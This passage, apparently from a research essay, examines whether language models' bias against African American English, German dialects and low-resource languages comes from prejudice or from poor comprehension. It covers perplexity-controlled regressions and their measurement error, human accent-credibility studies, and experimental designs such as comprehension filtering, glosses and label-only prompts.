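Here *y* is how strongly the judge prefers one answer to the other, and Δ is the difference in their log perplexities. The second regression adds a separate term for each language. If language bias were only a preference for low perplexity, these terms would not improve the prediction.

They did improve it, by a statistically significant amount on an F-test. The correlation between preference and the perplexity difference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Language added the most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

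Judges' preferences vary with perplexity, but perplexity does not explain all of the language bias. The rest is not necessarily prejudice, since two of the judges did little better than chance in Yoruba and Swahili and so probably misread many answers. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages, as Yang's misleadingly low figure for Khmer showed. If tokenizers split Yoruba into many small, predictable pieces, its perplexity would understate how unfamiliar the language is, and the regression would attribute too much of the bias to the language itself.

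The study did not test dialects. African American English and Standard American English share most of their vocabulary, so tokenizers should cause fewer problems, but it would be just as hard to rule out that the model misread the text.

### Accents and credibility

Psychologists have asked a similar question about people. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, had 28 Americans listen to trivia statements such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can". The listeners marked how true each one seemed on a 14-centimetre line. The marks averaged 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for speakers with mild foreign accents and 6.84 cm for speakers with heavy accents.

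To rule out prejudice about what foreigners know, the researchers told participants that the speakers were only reading statements the experimenter had written, and had each participant record a few statements too. They concluded that people mistake the effort of understanding an accent for a sign that the statement is false. In a second experiment, they told 27 listeners that the study was about this effect. The listeners then rated mildly accented statements as true as native ones, but still rated heavily accented statements as less true.

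Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, found no effect of accent on truth ratings among 65 students. They also added background noise to a native speaker's recordings, which made the statements harder to understand but no less believable. This test is useful because noise does not suggest that the speaker belongs to any group. However, each version had only 12 to 26 listeners and could have missed a small effect.

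*Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) reviews one later study that reproduced the original effect and a Swiss study that did not. In its experiment, 60 Italians heard statements from either native speakers or foreign speakers from 16 countries. People tend to find a statement more believable the second time they hear it. If an accent makes speech harder to process, repetition should increase belief less for foreign speakers, but it increased belief about as much in both groups. Other listeners rated the foreign speakers less favourably as people, yet this bias did not affect how true the statements seemed.

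In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues repeated the later study that had reproduced the effect. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed because accent affected neither comprehension nor truth ratings. But the theory predicts no difference in credibility if listeners understood the accent as well as native speech, so this result is little evidence for or against it.

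Ease of understanding seems to have a clearer effect on ratings of the speaker, which are closer to what matched guise probing measures. Marko Dragojevic and Howard Giles argued in 2016 that speech that is hard to process causes negative feelings, and that listeners then rate the speaker lower. *Comprehension under threat* (Shum, Tse and Wright, 2026) reviews experiments in which subtitles improved ratings of non-native speakers and background noise worsened them. Subtitles and noise change how easy a speaker is to understand without changing the accent, so a stereotype triggered by the accent cannot by itself explain the results. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich, 2026) reports that the effect on ratings of employability also depends on what listeners believe about accented speakers.

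Prejudice can also make speech seem harder to understand. Shum and colleagues had native Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong rate people who spoke Cantonese with a mainland Chinese accent. Listeners who felt more threatened by mainland Chinese people found the speakers harder to understand and rated them as less competent. In an earlier study they cite, instructors with more negative attitudes toward international students' language skills rated non-native speech as less comprehensible but transcribed it about as accurately as other instructors.

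These findings about people may not apply to language models. A person feels the effort of following a difficult speaker, whereas a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however surprising the token is. A model could still rate unfamiliar text lower if, for example, unusual wording in its training data often appeared beside complaints about bad writing. The research on people is a reason to test models for this bias, but it isn't evidence that they have it.

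### Why controlling for perplexity is not enough

Researchers could try to separate prejudice from poor comprehension with a regression like the one in *Fairness or Fluency?*, using each text's dialect and perplexity to predict how strongly it evokes stereotypes. If AAE still evoked stronger stereotypes than SAE at the same perplexity, they might attribute the remaining gap to prejudice. But perplexity is an imperfect measure of comprehension, so some gap would remain even if there were no prejudice.

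Suppose a text's bias score depends only on how hard the text is for the model to understand, and each unit of difficulty adds β to the score. If AAE texts are on average Δ units harder than SAE texts, the average gap in bias between the dialects is βΔ.

The researchers can't observe difficulty, so they use the logarithm of perplexity, *x*, instead:

$$x=d+e$$

The error *e* comes from things like names and spellings that are hard to predict but easy to understand. Assume for now that it is unrelated to difficulty and averages zero in both dialects. The reliability of perplexity, *r*, is the share of its variation within each dialect that comes from difficulty:

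$$r=\frac{\operatorname{var}(d)}{\operatorname{var}(d)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

The regression estimates the effect of perplexity by comparing texts within the same dialect. If one AAE tweet has an *x* one unit higher than another, it is on average only *r* units harder to understand, because the rest of the difference is error. The estimated effect is therefore β*r* instead of β. AAE texts are Δ units higher than SAE texts on *x*, so controlling for perplexity removes β*r*Δ of the gap:

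$$\text{remaining gap}=\beta\Delta-\beta r\Delta=(1-r)\,\beta\Delta$$

For example, if β is 0.10, Δ is 1 and *r* is 0.5, the full gap is 0.10. The estimated coefficient on *x* is only 0.05, so the regression attributes 0.05 of the gap to perplexity and the other 0.05 to dialect. The part attributed to dialect looks like prejudice, although poor comprehension caused the whole gap.

Collecting more texts would make the estimate of 0.05 more precise, and so more statistically significant, but it would not solve the problem. Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni warned psychologists about this in 2016. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their perplexity scores could have made the effect of language look larger than it was.

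The error can also work in the other direction. AAE's rarity and its varied spelling raise its perplexity without necessarily making it harder to understand. Suppose that the average difference in *x* between the dialects is *k* times the difference in difficulty. The remaining gap is then

$$(1-rk)\,\beta\Delta$$

With *r* at 0.5 and *k* at 3, this is −0.05. If real prejudice added 0.05 to the bias against AAE, the two would cancel and the regression would show no prejudice. But *k* could be below 1 if the model often misread familiar-looking words such as "been". Without knowing *r* and *k*, researchers cannot tell whether the regression overstates or understates prejudice.

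Researchers could estimate both by asking the model questions about a sample of the texts. But if the questions test comprehension well, researchers can use the answers directly instead of relying on perplexity.

### Keeping only texts the model understood

One way to test whether misreading causes the bias is to measure bias only on texts the model demonstrably understands. For "Sue be singing in church", researchers could ask the model whether Sue often sings there or is singing there now. They would keep the sentence only if the model answered correctly for both the AAE and the SAE version. If the bias was as strong on these texts as on the full set, misreading could not be its main cause.

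Some texts that the model misread would still pass because it guessed correctly. Suppose that a model understands half of the AAE texts and guesses on the rest, with two possible answers to each question. With one question per text, it gets 75% right, and a third of those correct answers are guesses. If it must instead answer three independent questions correctly for each text, only about 11% of the texts that pass would do so by guessing.

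A fall in bias would be harder to interpret because the texts a model understands may contain fewer AAE features, and Hofmann and colleagues found that sentences with fewer of these features evoke weaker stereotypes. Bias could fall because the remaining texts are less recognisable as AAE. Comparing understood and misread texts that have the same AAE features would reduce this problem.

The comprehension questions should also go in a separate prompt. Asking about a text just before asking about its writer might change how the model responds to the writer.

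### Matching texts on perplexity

Matching AAE and control texts on perplexity is a better test of unfamiliarity than of comprehension, because perplexity measures familiarity fairly directly. The control texts should be easy for the model to understand and not suggest a stereotyped group, so old-fashioned or technical standard English could work well. If unfamiliarity alone caused the bias, a model should also rate the writer of an unusual but clear scientific sentence as less intelligent. If it didn't, something other than perplexity would have to explain why AAE has a different effect.

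No single control would be enough, because each kind of text has its own associations, such as education for scientific writing and carelessness for typing errors. Comparing several kinds of text with the same perplexity would show whether unfamiliarity has a consistent effect.

Pairing AAE and SAE texts by perplexity does not ensure that the model understands them equally well, for the same reason that the regression fails. Under the simple assumptions above, the AAE text in a matched pair is still harder by (1 − *r*)Δ on average, which is half a unit when *r* is 0.5 and Δ is 1. Matching perplexity more closely would not remove this difference.

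### Explaining the text to the model

Researchers could test whether unfamiliarity causes bias by adding a gloss, a short explanation of what the text means, and seeing whether the bias falls. Because this changes the model's comprehension directly, they would not need to measure it perfectly.

If a gloss before the tweet explains that "finna" means "about to", the word becomes easier both to predict and to understand, so either change could explain a fall in bias. A gloss after the tweet doesn't change the tweet's perplexity in a model such as GPT-2, which predicts each token only from the ones before it. The model can still use the gloss when it predicts an adjective for the writer. If a gloss after the tweet reduced the bias, better comprehension would therefore be the more likely reason.

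The gloss could have other effects. A paraphrase in SAE might make the whole prompt look less like AAE, and a note about "African American English" would name the group that the stereotype concerns. A good experiment would therefore include:

- the AAE text with a correct gloss
- the AAE text with a note of similar length and style that does not help to explain it
- the SAE text with each kind of note.

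If misreading contributes to the bias, the correct gloss should reduce the gap between AAE and SAE more than the unhelpful note does. Researchers would also need to check that the gloss improves the model's answers to comprehension questions. If it doesn't, they couldn't conclude anything about misreading from unchanged bias.

Training a model on more AAE is a less precise way to change comprehension, because it would also make the dialect more familiar and might help the model to recognise AAE speakers. Any of these three effects could cause a change in bias.

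### Stable predictions

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduced a measure that looks like a control for comprehension but is not one. Conditional Dialect Group Invariance, or cDGI, is how often a model gives the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same sentiment label, counting only tweets that keep their label after translation into SAE and back:

$$\text{cDGI}=P(y_{\text{AAE}}=y_{\text{SAE}}\mid y_{\text{AAE}}=y_{\text{back}})$$

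Here each *y* is the label for one version, and a score of 1 means that the dialect never changes the label.

This filter for bad translations made little difference. Agreement between AAE and SAE rose from 0.849 to 0.866 for Gemma 3 and from 0.468 to 0.525 for Llama 3.1 70B. Across the six models, 82% to 95% of the disagreement remained, so bad translations probably do not explain most of it.

A stable label can still be wrong. A model that always misreads the remote-past "been" as "used to" might label both AAE versions of a tweet as negative and the SAE version as positive. The tweet would pass the stability test, and cDGI would count the disagreement as dialect bias, even though misreading caused it. Requiring the model to correctly answer questions about the tweet's meaning would address this.

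The labels also describe the tweet's sentiment, not its writer. A model could label tweets in the two dialects differently without stereotyping the writers, or label them identically and still rate the AAE writer less favorably.

### Naming the dialect without showing it

The most direct way to rule out misreading and unfamiliarity as causes of bias is to leave out the dialect text. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* did this in its adjective and decision tasks by replacing the passages with a label.

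Across ten models, six traits and both ways of presenting the writers, the bias was significant in 113 of 120 results in the adjective task and 117 of 120 in the decision task. Bias scores ran from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always made the stereotypical choice. When given only a label, GPT-5 Mini and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 both scored 0.98 for associating dialect writers with being uneducated.

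The label often had a stronger effect than the text:

| Task | Significant differences between label and text | Share in which the label produced more bias |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning adjectives | 44 of 60 | 70% |
| Making decisions | 52 of 60 | 88% |

These results show that models can be biased against dialect speakers without misreading anything or reacting to unfamiliar text. The models must have learned associations with the group itself. Some of these associations may reflect real differences, since German dialects are more common in rural areas, but that would not justify recommending dialect writers for less skilled jobs.

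The models had to choose between two writers and were given no other information about them, so even a slight tendency to associate dialect with poor education could lead a model to make the same choice nearly every time. A score of 0.98 therefore shows that the association is consistent, but not that it is strong. A dialect passage also has a topic and a style that might affect the choice, which could make the bias less consistent than with a label.

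Dialect text may produce bias because the model recognises Bavarian and applies the same stereotype, because it misreads the passage, or because it marks the passage down for being unfamiliar. The effect of the label does not show how much each cause contributes.

The German results are weaker evidence about AAE, because the stereotypes and the models' training differ. Developers have worked to suppress openly racist answers but have probably paid less attention to Bavarian. When Hofmann and colleagues named Black people in the prompt, GPT-4's associations were much more favourable than when they used AAE text, the reverse of the usual German pattern. However, their label named a race rather than a way of writing, as the German one did, so a closer equivalent would be "a person who writes in African American English".

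Even with that label, a model that has learned to avoid offensive statements about Black people could give a misleadingly polite answer. Bias in response to the label would show that the model has a group stereotype, but a model that shows no bias there could still apply the stereotype when it sees AAE text. Researchers could make the cue less obvious by showing the model an SAE text and mentioning, among other details about the writer, that they usually write in AAE.
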